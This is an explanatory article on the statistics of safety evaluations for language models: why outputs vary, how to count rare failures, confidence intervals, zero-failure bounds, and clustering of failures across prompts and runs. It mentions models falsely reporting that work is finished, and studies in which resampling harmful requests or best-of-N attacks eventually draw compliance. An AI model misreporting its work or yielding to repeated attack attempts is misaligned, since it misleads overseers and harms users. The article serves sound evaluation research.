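# Detecting two-mode behaviour and switching rates in samples of AI model outputs

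## What is sampled and what is estimated

Developers test language models by sending them prompts, collecting the outputs and counting how many show some unwanted behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a poison or falsely reporting that work is finished. The result is usually a single rate, such as 2%, which doesn't show how the failures are distributed. They may be spread evenly over all outputs, concentrated on a few prompts, or grouped in stretches after which the model recovers. The test itself may also cause some or all of the failures. Telling these cases apart is a statistical problem, and ecologists and climate scientists worked on versions of it long before language models existed.

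### Why outputs vary

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a score z for every token in a fixed vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here T is the temperature, which the operator sets. Software then draws one token at random in proportion to these probabilities and appends it to the text. The model computes new scores for the next position.

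*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through a toy customer-service agent with four possible next steps: look up the order (score 2.5), escalate the case (1.35), ask a question (1.0), or deny the request (−1.0). At temperature T = 1, the probability of denying the request is 1.9%. With the same scores, it falls to 0.1% at T = 0.5 and rises to 7.9% at T = 2. If denying the request is the failure, this agent has a small, steady failure rate that comes only from random sampling and depends on the temperature as much as on the model.

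One different token can matter a lot, because every later token depends on it. The effect can be even larger in an agent, which is a model that calls tools and acts on the results. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a few changed tokens may turn an order lookup into an escalation, which gives the agent different information and changes the rest of the task.

At temperature 0 the software always takes the highest-scoring token, but commercial services still return different outputs for the same prompt. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports 80 different texts from 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" on an open-weight model at temperature 0. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The differences arose because the server processes many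 users' requests in batches whose size varies with load. Batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding. When the researchers used routines whose arithmetic does not depend on batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured this noise in token probabilities and found it negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. Numerical noise therefore rarely changes a token that was nearly certain, but it can change which token is chosen when the top candidates have similar probabilities.

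### Samples, runs, graders and rates

A sample is one output from a model for a given input. A run is one conversation or agent task, made of successive responses that share a context, so each response depends on what came before it. Usage varies, and Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, calls each attempt at a task a trial. Samples of the same prompt from separate runs share little besides the prompt if each run starts from a clean environment, while responses within one run share everything the run has accumulated.

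A grader is the person, rule or model that marks whether an output shows the behaviour. Rules are cheap and repeatable, but they reject valid answers in an unexpected form. Models can grade free text, but they sometimes grade the same output differently when run again. People are slow and expensive, and their grades are the standard for checking the other two.

The grader's mark is a yes or a no. Behind it lies a probability, for which Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give a definition. Let x be a prompt, let o be an output drawn at random from the model's outputs for x, and let B(o) equal 1 if the output shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. The elicitation probability of x is then

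p(x) = P( B(o) = 1 ).

A single output gives only a 0 or a 1, but p(x) can lie anywhere in between, so an evaluator has to sample the same prompt many times to estimate it. Jones and colleagues found many prompts with elicitation probabilities below 1% but above zero, including some that the model almost always refuses.

"Rate", used alone, means the probability that an output shows the behaviour, for stated prompts and conditions. Over a set of prompts it is the average of p(x), so it depends on the mix of prompts. It also depends, sometimes heavily, on the definition of failure. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) took 100 samples of each of 90 prompts at temperature 0. Google's small model Gemma 3N E4B failed in 5.4% of samples if only harmful content counted as failure, and in 19.5% if the lack of a clear refusal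 also counted. The corresponding figures for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B were 1.3% and 1.7%, and its rate rose to 7.8% when incoherent text counted too. Depending on the definition, Gemma failed between 2.5 and 11 times as often as GPT-OSS.

### Four explanations of one figure

Suppose an evaluator has fixed all this and measures 2%. Four views compete to explain the figure.

Under the single-rate view, every response has the same small chance of failure. Clusters of failures and stretches without failures then occur by chance, like the streaks in any long series of coin tosses.

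On the fixed-differences view, failure rates differ between prompts and between training runs of the same model, but each rate stays constant over time. Failures cluster on certain prompts because those prompts are consistently difficult for the model.

On the switching view, the model moves between states that persist over several responses, and the rate depends on the current state. The same prompt can therefore be safe at one point in a run and unsafe at another.

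On the measurement view, the pattern comes from the evaluation set-up, which is everything in the test except the model: prompts, tools, sampling settings, grader and any signs that it is a test. If so, changing the set-up while keeping the same model should make the pattern change or vanish.

### Three models with the same average

Three models can have the same 2% average rate of misbehaviour but different patterns across prompts and runs. In model A, every response has a 2% chance of misbehaviour. In model B, 4% of prompts have a misbehaviour rate of 50% and the rest have a rate of zero. In model C, the prompt makes no difference, but 4% of runs are in a bad state with a rate of 50% and the rest have a rate of zero. The average for both B and C is 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02.

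These models differ greatly for users. In a task of 20 responses, each to a different prompt, model A has a 33% chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.98²⁰), usually a single one. With model C, only 4% of such tasks contain any failures, but those contain ten on average. With model B, a user who keeps resending one of the bad prompts gets a failure after two attempts on average, while resending any other prompt never produces one. Prompts similar to model B's bad ones exist in practice. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sampled 876 harmful requests 20 times each, at several temperatures, from four small open-weight models. The model complied at least once in 454 request-model pairs, and for these the median expected number of attempts before the first compliance was two.

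The remedies differ as well. A developer can find model B's bad prompts and train on them or block them. An operator can restart a run of model C that has gone wrong. Neither step helps with model A, where only a better model or a check on every output would help.

Evaluators therefore want to know about modes and dwell times as well as averages. A mode is a peak in a distribution, here the distribution of rates, since the marks themselves can only be 0 or 1. Across prompts, model B has one peak at a rate of zero and another at 50%, with no prompt near the average of 2%. Model C has the same two peaks across runs. Dwell time is how long a model stays in a state before leaving it, measured in successive responses or in time. It determines how much harm a bad state can do before someone intervenes, and how often a monitor has to check. Some researchers have also proposed flickering, which is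 repeated switching between two states, as a warning that a system is about to change permanently.

### Why one response per prompt is not enough

Many safety benchmarks send each prompt once. Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000 prompts at random from a large pool and sends each one once, in its own run. Model A fails on any response with probability 0.02. Model B fails only on bad prompts, which are drawn with probability 0.04, and it fails on those with probability 0.5. Model C fails only in bad runs, which occur with probability 0.04, and it fails in those with probability 0.5. All three models therefore have an overall failure rate of 0.02. Because no prompt or run is repeated, the 1,000 pass/fail marks are independent, and the number of failures follows the same binomial distribution for each model, with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4.4. No analysis of the marks can tell the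 models apart, even with a million responses collected this way. The evaluator might notice that the failing prompts share a topic, but would need a different design to test whether the topic explains the failures.

The evaluator can collect the same 1,000 responses as 500 pairs and count the doubles, the pairs in which both responses show the misbehaviour. A pair can be two fresh samples of one prompt, each in its own run, or two successive responses to different prompts in one run.

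| Model | Both fail: one prompt, two separate runs | Both fail: two prompts, one run |
|---|---|---|
| A: every response at 2% | 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 | 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 |
| B: 4% of prompts at 50% | 0.04 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.01 | 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 |
| C: 4% of runs at 50% | 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 | 0.04 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.01 |

With model B, a failure shows that the prompt is a bad one, so a second sample of that prompt fails half the time. A different prompt in the same run still has a 2% chance of failing. With model C, a failure shows that the run is a bad one, so any prompt in the rest of that run is more likely to fail. It doesn't change the chance of failure in a new run.

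In 500 pairs, the expected number of doubles is 0.2 if failures are independent and 5 if they cluster. A workable rule is to conclude that they cluster if at least two doubles occur. If failures are independent, the probability of a double is 0.0004, so the chance of no doubles is 0.9996⁵⁰⁰ = 0.819 and the chance of exactly one is 0.164. The false-alarm rate, which is the chance of two or more, is therefore just under 2%. If failures cluster, the probability of a double is 0.01, and the chances of none and of exactly one are 0.007 and 0.033. The power, which is the probability of detecting real clustering, is therefore 96%. Requiring only one double would raise the false-alarm rate to 18%, and requiring three would cut the power to 88%. Running both designs separately takes 2,000 responses, but 1,500 are enough if the first response of each two-prompt run also serves as one of the two fresh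 samples of its prompt.

These figures depend on the numbers in the example. If 20% of prompts had a rate of 10%, the average would still be 2%, but the probability that a pair is a double would be only 0.002, and the rule would detect the clustering 26% of the time. If every prompt had a rate of 4% instead of 2%, chance alone would produce two or more doubles in 19% of tests, so the evaluator has to set the threshold from the measured rate.

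If a run contains two bad responses, the first may have provoked the second by staying in the context, so the pair doesn't establish that a state existed beforehand. Two responses are also too few to measure how long a state lasts; that requires longer runs.

Published data already allow a check of the first kind. Broadwater's shorter paper on the same method, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), reports three samples per prompt from four models. One model failed in about 32% of samples. If every prompt had that failure rate, about 31% of prompts (0.68³) would have produced no failures in three samples, but roughly two-thirds produced none. A single rate for all prompts therefore does not fit that model. However, the samples were taken at temperature 0, where repeated outputs are often nearly identical, so the setting may explain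 part of the concentration of failures in some prompts. Repeated sampling of one prompt also provides no evidence about model C, however many samples an evaluator takes, as long as each comes from a separate run. Broadwater treats independence between responses as an approximation and lists correlated failures and agent memory among the things the method does not model.

### A faultless model with a faulty grader

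Suppose a fourth model never misbehaves, but the grader wrongly flags 2% of harmless outputs at random. Single responses are then flagged at a rate of 2%, and each kind of pair has two flags with probability 0.0004. These rates are the same as model A's, so more sampling cannot distinguish the two models. Someone has to read the flagged outputs, which is not much work at about 20 per 1,000.

Graders make random errors. Larsen looked at prompts where a model's five responses at temperature 0 were byte-identical, so any difference in their labels had to come from the grader, which was itself a language model. The grader gave mixed labels on 9 of 154 such prompts for Qwen 2.5 7B and on 1 of 643 for Llama 3.1 8B. An error rate measured on one model's outputs evidently does not carry over to another's.

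Faults in the set-up can also produce results that look like the clustered models. A defective answer key fails the same prompts every time, which looks like model B. In one benchmark Anthropic describes, CORE-Bench, the grader rejected "96.12" because the key read "96.124991…". Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95% after researchers fixed this and other faults and gave the model a less restrictive software harness. Leftover files or a shortage of memory can make several trials fail together. If such a fault lasts for a whole run, it looks like model C. If it affects two samples of one prompt that run side by side, it looks like model B. An evaluator can guard against this by running the two samples at different times on clean machines. Anthropic's rule is not to take a score at face value until someone has looked into the details of the test and read some of the transcripts.

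## One fixed rate: counting failures and their margins of error

The single-rate view has one parameter, the failure rate p, which determines how many failures to expect in a test, how they will be spaced, and how much the count will vary between repeats. The other views add parameters, such as a second rate or a probability of switching, which can improve the fit to existing data even when they capture only noise. The single rate is therefore the natural null hypothesis, which an evaluator keeps until the data contradict it.

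A fixed failure rate can also describe a program whose answer to any particular input is always right or always wrong. Butler and Finelli modelled conventional software this way in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), giving it a constant probability of failure per input. The randomness comes from the stream of inputs. Model B from the previous section gave binomial counts for the same reason.

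### Streaks without states

Suppose a model gives 1,000 independent responses, each with a 2% chance of failure. Two neighbouring responses differ if the first is good and the second bad, or the reverse, so the expected number of changes between good and bad is

999 × 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 ≈ 39.

The model has no states, but on a plot such a series can easily look as if it came from a system that switches between them. Failures occur once in 50 responses on average, but the longest run without a failure averages about 175 responses. About two failures in each series come within five responses of the previous one, and roughly a third of series contain at least two failures in a row.

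If outcomes are independent, a series with exactly 20 failures should have 39.2 changes on average, with a standard deviation of only 1.2. If the 20 failures came in four solid blocks, there would be about eight changes, far fewer than chance could plausibly explain. A single low failure rate therefore produces frequent changes, while persistent states would produce too few for the number of failures.

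### Intervals around a counted rate

If n independent responses each fail with probability p, the probability of exactly k failures is

P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] p^k (1 − p)^(n − k).

The usual estimate of p is p̂ = k/n, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For 20 failures in 1,000 responses, the standard error is about 0.44 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. Three methods are common.

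The Wald interval relies on a normal approximation and takes the standard error at the observed rate: p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), with z = 1.96. The Wilson interval contains every candidate rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of p̂, with the standard error calculated from the candidate rate. Solving for the limits gives

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the binomial formula directly. If k failures are observed, the lower limit is the failure rate at which the probability of k or more failures is 2.5%, and the upper limit is the rate at which the probability of k or fewer is 2.5%. For 20 failures in 1,000, the Wilson formula gives a centre of 2.18% and a half-width of 0.89 points. The table also includes two smaller tests.

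| Result | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 failures in 1,000 | 1.13% to 2.87% | 1.30% to 3.07% | 1.23% to 3.07% |
| 1 failure in 50 | −1.9% to 5.9% | 0.35% to 10.5% | 0.05% to 10.6% |
| 0 failures in 50 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 7.1% | 0% to 7.1% |

The choice of method hardly matters with 1,000 responses, but it does with 50, where the Wald interval can include negative rates. Clopper-Pearson guarantees at least 95% coverage but is often wider than necessary, while Wilson's coverage stays close to 95% and sometimes falls a little short. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) uses Wilson intervals because its groups of tasks are small and many of its rates are near zero.

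*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) ran simulations using realistic success rates from tests of agents that operate computer applications. Many of these rates were near 0 or 1. With three runs per task, which is common in that field, the 95% Wald interval contained the true rate only 25% of the time, while the Wilson interval contained it about 95% of the time. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, can also be unreliable. In simulations in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), its basic version rarely reached 95% coverage when the true proportion was 0.95, which is equivalent to a failure rate of 5%.

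### When no failure appears

The Wald interval shrinks to a single point when k = 0 because its standard error is then zero. The bootstrap also gives a single point, since any resample of 50 clean responses is again 50 clean responses. Samples with no failures are common when the failure rate is low. At a true rate of 2%, 36% of tests with 50 responses contain no failures (0.98⁵⁰), and both methods then give an interval from 0 to 0, which excludes the true rate.

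In *Scoring What Matters*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) ran diagnostics on this problem for comparisons between versions of a language model. They look at the difference between two scores on a scale from 1 to 10, which lies between −9 and 9. If both versions return the same text in every draw, every difference is zero, and both the bootstrap and the Student interval (a small-sample version of the normal method) can shrink to zero width. Methods that use the known range of the scores keep a positive width. With 64 identical draws on one prompt, a conservative bound based on that range still allows a mean difference of 0.504 points, and lowering it to 0.05 takes 663 identical draws. Zhang and colleagues also note that a zero-width interval is correct when the true difference is exactly zero. However, the same interval can occur when the true difference is not zero.

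For failure counts there is a simple remedy. The probability of seeing no failures in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand formalised in 1983. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces its use in medicine, where Eypasch and colleagues argued in 1995 that surgeons should report an upper bound for complications that have not yet occurred. The rule gives a one-sided bound. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is about 3.7/n, so evaluators should state which one they report. The rule covers only one kind of failure. If an evaluator tests for 20 kinds, sees none of them, and wants all 20 bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, a simple correction raises each bound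 to about 6/n.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), from the security company APIsec, applies the rule to well-known safety benchmarks. AdvBench has 520 harmful requests, so a clean result, with no failures, puts the upper bound at 0.57%, or one in 174. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would still produce a clean result 59% of the time, compared with 0.5% of the time for a model with a true rate of 1%. A clean result is therefore strong evidence against a 1% failure rate but weak evidence against a 0.1% rate.

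Measuring a failure rate takes many more samples than ruling it out. The relative standard error of an estimated rate is √((1 − p)/(np)). For small p, this is about 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of failures. Reaching a relative standard error of 10% therefore takes about 100 failures, however rare they are.

| True rate | Clean samples needed to rule it out | Samples needed to measure it to within 10% |
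|---|---|---|
| 2% | 150 | 4,900 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 1 million |
| One in a million | 3 million | 100 million |

These numbers apply to independent samples from the model under test. Related samples carry less information, by a factor called the design effect. Sampling from an altered model that fails more often can reduce the number of samples needed. Comparing two rates usually takes more samples than bounding one.

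### How many samples per prompt

Broadwater's two 2026 papers examine how estimates stabilise when an evaluator samples the same prompts repeatedly. The calibration phase tested only Gemma 3N E4B, with 100 samples per prompt at each temperature. Average failure rates were about 5.5% at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. The main phase tested four models on the 90 prompts described earlier, five from each of 18 risk categories. Broadwater took 100 samples per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. Estimates stabilised after about 20 to 50 samples per prompt, with diminishing returns from further sampling.

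Three samples were too few to reveal most intermittent failures in Broadwater's shorter paper, where 81.7% of the prompt-model pairs produced none. If samples are independent, the estimated average failure rate is unbiased even with one sample per prompt, so the paper's conclusion that shallow testing systematically underestimates risk needs qualifying. The share of prompts with at least one failure does grow with sampling. For prompts with a 2% failure rate, it is 6% after three samples, 33% after 20 and 87% after 100. If an evaluator counts the prompts that never failed, the model will therefore seem to get worse as testing continues, although its failure rate is constant.

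A running average of failures can level off before it is precise. The 50th sample can move it by at most two percentage points, so it flattens whatever the true rate is. At a rate of 2%, the standard error after 50 samples of one prompt is also 2 points, as large as the rate itself. Twenty to 50 samples can distinguish a prompt that fails half the time from one that almost never fails, but not a 1% failure rate from a 3% one. Averages over all 90 prompts are more precise, so they are the better use of such data.

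Broadwater also suggests that evaluators could stop sampling once an estimate has converged. This would save money, but ordinary 95% intervals are designed for a sample size chosen in advance. If someone checks after every response and stops when the result looks good, the interval will miss the true rate more than 5% of the time. Confidence sequences are intervals that stay valid under repeated checking, but they are wider.

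Between temperatures 0 and 0.8, the rates of three of the four models changed little, while that of GPT-OSS 20B fell from about 8% to 3%. Intervals based on the counts don't include the uncertainty from grader errors. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini graded all 72,620 outputs, and Broadwater reviewed 100 of the labels by hand. Even if all 100 were correct, the grader's error rate could be as high as 3% by the rule of three, more than double the 1.3% of GPT-OSS outputs that it labelled harmful.

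### What testing alone cannot show

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, wrote about software that controls aircraft and nuclear reactors. Suppose aircraft software must have at most a one-in-a-billion (10⁻⁹) chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. If failures occur at a constant rate, software that just meets this requirement will run for an average of about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, before it fails. Testers running ten copies at once would wait an average of 114,000 years for the first failure, and those running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years. A constant rate is the easier case, because a rate that changed during the flight would need a separate estimate for each moment.

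They then examined two ways around the problem. One is to extrapolate from the debugging record, since the failure rate falls as programmers find and remove bugs. In one program from an earlier experiment, it fell from 0.98 per input to 0.0008 over the first six recorded stages of bug removal. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program met the requirement, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

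The other is redundancy, in which three teams write the same program separately and the system follows the majority. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the versions fail independently, at least two fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions on a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testing also can't establish independence at the rates that matter, because if joint failures occurred once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably show none. Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept a less demanding requirement or give up on showing by experiment that a system meets the original one.

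Others in the field largely agree. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the reliability levels that can be scientifically justified "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, with the caveat that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

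The same arithmetic applies to language models, but the costs differ. Butler and Finelli assumed that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of an expensive system, whereas a developer can run thousands of copies of a language model in parallel. In Broadwater's cost example, 50 graded samples of each of 225 prompts cost about $0.95. At that price, three million samples would cost about $250, although larger models and long agent tasks cost far more. For short answers, cost need not stop an evaluator from ruling out a rate of one in a million.

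The grader and the prompts are harder to scale up. If the grader recognises only half of all failures, a test that finds none gives a bound of 6/n instead of 3/n. The bound also applies only to the kind of prompts in the test. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user requests and found that benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real ones. Without an assumption linking benchmark prompts to real requests, a benchmark run with no failures places no upper limit on the failure rate in ordinary use. Even a rate of one in a million may not be low enough, because a service that answers 100 million requests a day would still have 100 failures daily.

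### What a prior or other evidence can add

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible rates before the test, and updates it with the results. A flat prior hardly changes the bound, which becomes about 3/(n + 1) after n clean samples. A prior that favours low rates works like additional clean samples. Claiming a rate below one in a million from 10,000 clean samples requires a prior equivalent to about 2.99 million more. Such a prior may be justified, but the claim then depends almost entirely on it, so the argument should be about where the prior came from.

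Kaur uses odds to compare two hypotheses, that the failure rate is p and that it is p/2. Each clean response multiplies the odds on the higher rate by (1 − p)/(1 − p/2). With 520 clean responses and p = 1%, the combined factor is 0.073, so a 50% probability of the higher rate falls to 7%. With p = 0.1%, the factor is 0.77 and the probability falls only to 44%.

How small the factor should be depends on the stakes. Suppose a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. Starting from even odds, the regulator needs a factor of 0.01, which takes about 92,000 clean samples if p is one in 10,000. If other evidence has already reduced the odds to one in ten, a factor of 0.1 is enough, but this tenfold reduction in the odds only halves the number of samples, to about 46,000.

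A better test can help more than a larger one. If a team of expert attackers would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failed campaign lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. That is as much as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts provide when p is 0.1%. These success rates are illustrative. Real ones are hard to obtain, because evaluators would have to try the same attack on a model known to be unsafe and on acceptable ones. A campaign counts as one trial even if it includes hundreds of prompts, because each attempt builds on the last.

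### Current advice on error bars

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) urges evaluators to treat a test as an experiment and its questions as a sample from a larger population. The paper, from Anthropic, gives formulas for analysing one model, comparing two and planning the size of a test. A few months later, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argued against using intervals based on the central limit theorem, such as Wald's, for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. It compares them with Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and Bayesian intervals, and includes code for all three alternatives.

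Government bodies have since issued guidance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) in July. It recommends reporting standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals (the Bayesian equivalent) with every result, running several trials per test item, and using a power analysis to choose the number of items. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, favours statistical models that estimate the difficulty of each item and separate the sources of variation.

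This guidance only partly fits rare misbehaviour. The network's document mainly covers tests of what a model can do, and it excludes adversarial testing and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Kaur proposes a more specific template for reporting a test that finds no failures. It includes the exact numbers of failures and independent trials in the same unit, the number of responses per prompt, and a Clopper-Pearson upper bound, with a separate bound that accounts for related prompts.

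The unit matters because developers often sample each prompt several times. Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model gave four harmful cases among 328 prompts, which puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But the model had answered each prompt five times, and the report did not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found similar difficulties in developers' reports of zero or near-zero results. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, while an Anthropic result counted tasks with 30 attempts at each. Neither count can be used directly as n in the rule of three, and a reported "0%" may be a small positive rate that was rounded down.

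## Fixed differences between prompts and between training runs

The more failure rates differ between tasks, the closer 30 attempts at one task come to counting as a single trial instead of 30. On the fixed-differences view, they differ a lot, because most prompts are safe and a few are not. Training runs can differ in the same way. A developer who repeats one training recipe with new random seeds may get several sound models and one faulty one, each of which behaves consistently.

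### Two peaks without switching

Suppose an evaluator takes 50 samples of each of 1,000 prompts from model B, which fails half the time on 4% of prompts and never on the rest. The histogram of failures per prompt has one peak of about 960 prompts at zero and another of about 40 prompts between roughly 18 and 32. The peaks come from the two groups of prompts. The model never changes, although the histogram could be mistaken for that of a system with a good and a bad state.

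Fixed differences between prompts are the most convincing explanation when every sample comes from a separate run, because no state can carry over between samples unless the operator changes something between them. If failures still cluster on certain prompts, the cause must be the prompts or how the grader treats them.

Sampling at a low temperature usually produces two peaks in the distribution of failure rates across prompts. Repeated samples of a prompt become nearly identical, so its failure rate moves toward either 0 or 1. If the model fails on some prompts and handles the rest, the distribution has a peak at each end, regardless of its shape at T = 1.

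Fixed differences between prompts also explain why success rates averaged over whole benchmarks approach 100% along a power law as the number of samples per prompt grows. On a single prompt with rate p, the chance that at least one of k samples shows the behaviour is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so the gap to 100% shrinks exponentially as k grows. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found this exponential pattern on each of 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests. The average rises much more slowly because prompts with tiny rates make up most of the remaining gap once the easier prompts have produced the behaviour. Under mild conditions, a power law with exponent b appears if and only if the density of rates near zero behaves like p^(b − 1). This also explains why the average for Meta's Llama 3 8B, a known exception, rose faster than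 any power law. That model answered every harmful request at least once within the sampling budget, so it had no tail of very low rates to slow the average.

### The beta-binomial model

An evaluator never sees a prompt's elicitation probability directly, only a count of k failures in m samples. The beta-binomial model links the two. It assumes that each prompt's rate p is a draw from a beta distribution, whose density is

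f(p) = p^(α − 1) (1 − p)^(β − 1) / B(α, β),

where B(α, β) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. The average rate is α/(α + β). Given its rate, each prompt then produces independent failures, and the probability of k failures in m samples is

P(k) = [m! / (k! (m − k)!)] B(k + α, m − k + β) / B(α, β).

The density of the beta distribution rises without limit as the rate approaches 0 if α is below 1, and as the rate approaches 1 if β is below 1. The distribution is therefore U-shaped when both parameters are below 1. When both are above 1, it has a single peak between 0 and 1.

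No beta distribution has one peak at zero and another in the middle, so none can fit model B. The beta distribution with model B's average and spread has α ≈ 0.02 and β ≈ 1.02, and its only peak is at zero. An evaluator who fitted only a beta distribution would miss the second group of prompts, which is one reason to use formal tests for two modes as well.

Real prompt sets may not be U-shaped either. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fitted the model to 159 harmful requests under several automated attacks and often found α below 1 and β below 2. That range includes both U-shaped distributions and distributions that decline from a single peak at zero.

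The spread of failure rates across prompts matters once anyone samples a prompt more than a few times. Feng and colleagues ran a simulation using a beta distribution with α = 0.4 and β = 4, which has an average rate of 9.1%. If every prompt had that rate, almost all would fail at least once in 100 samples. Under the beta distribution, 26% of prompts never fail in 100 samples, and 11% never fail in 1,000. The average is also not enough to tell which of two attacks is worse. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, one attack succeeded less often than another on the first attempt but had succeeded on more of the requests by the fifteenth.

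Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, recommend fitting the beta-binomial to the raw counts. The common alternative, fitting a regression line to the curve of average success against the number of attempts, uses points that vary in precision and are not independent, because they all come from the same samples. Another shortcut is to treat each prompt's observed proportion as its true rate, which implies that any prompt with no failures in 100 samples is perfectly safe.

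Feng and colleagues measured the cost of that second shortcut. Let F(m) be the share of prompts with at least one failure in m samples. Their forecast for a larger number N is

F(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − F(m)) (m/N)^α.

If 60% of prompts have failed after 100 samples and α is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 samples is 84%. Across twelve combinations of attack, model and grader, forecasts for 1,000 samples based on 100 were off by an average of 1.7 percentage points. Forecasts that used the observed proportions without adjustment were off by 12.0 points.

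Forecasts this accurate support fixed differences as the explanation for samples from separate runs, but they don't rule out switching within a run. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly assume that every attempt is a fresh draw with a fixed probability, which excludes attempts that build on earlier ones. That assumption fails in a long agent task, where each step builds on the steps before it.

### What repeated samples are worth

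The correlation between two samples of the same prompt, ρ, is the variance of the rates across prompts divided by μ(1 − μ), where μ is the average rate. Under the beta-binomial model it equals 1/(α + β + 1). If an evaluator draws prompts at random and samples each one m times, the variance of the estimated average rate grows by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

In model B, the variance of the rates is 0.04 × 0.5² − 0.02² = 0.0096, and μ(1 − μ) is 0.0196, so ρ is about 0.49. With 50 samples per prompt, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.49, or about 25. The table shows the effective sample size of 1,000 responses from model B under four designs.

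| Prompts × samples | Design effect | Equivalent independent responses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.44 points |
| 500 × 2 | 1.5 | 671 | 0.54 points |
| 100 × 10 | 5.4 | 185 | 1.0 points |
| 20 × 50 | 25 | 40 | 2.2 points |

However many samples an evaluator takes of one prompt, they give no more information than 1/ρ independent responses, which is about two for model B. The last design can also miss every bad prompt. This happens with 44% of random sets of twenty prompts, and the evaluator then sees 1,000 clean responses. The rule of three with n = 1,000 would put the failure rate below 0.3%, when it is really 2%. The evaluator should apply the rule to the prompts instead, because twenty clean prompts are compatible with a share of bad prompts as high as 14%.

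This applies when the prompts represent a larger population. An evaluator who cares only about those 20 prompts has no uncertainty about which prompts to include, so repeated sampling is the right way to measure their rates. New prompts usually improve an estimate of the average over future requests more than new samples of old prompts do, although the evaluator needs at least two samples of some prompts to estimate ρ.

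### Forecasting the worst prompt

A service that receives millions of prompts will get some that are worse than any in the test set. Jones and colleagues proposed a five-step method for forecasting how bad the worst one will be.

1. Draw m test prompts and measure each elicitation probability p, either by repeated sampling or by calculating the probability of one particular output from the model's token probabilities.
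2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A rate of one in a million has a score of −2.6, a rate of 1% has −1.5, and a rate of 50% has 0.4.
3. Rank the prompts by score. A fraction S of about i/m have scores at least as high as the i-th. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores. The slope a is negative.
4. Among n new prompts, the worst should lie near the score that one prompt in n exceeds. Setting S = 1/n gives ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a.
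5. Convert back to a probability: p = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

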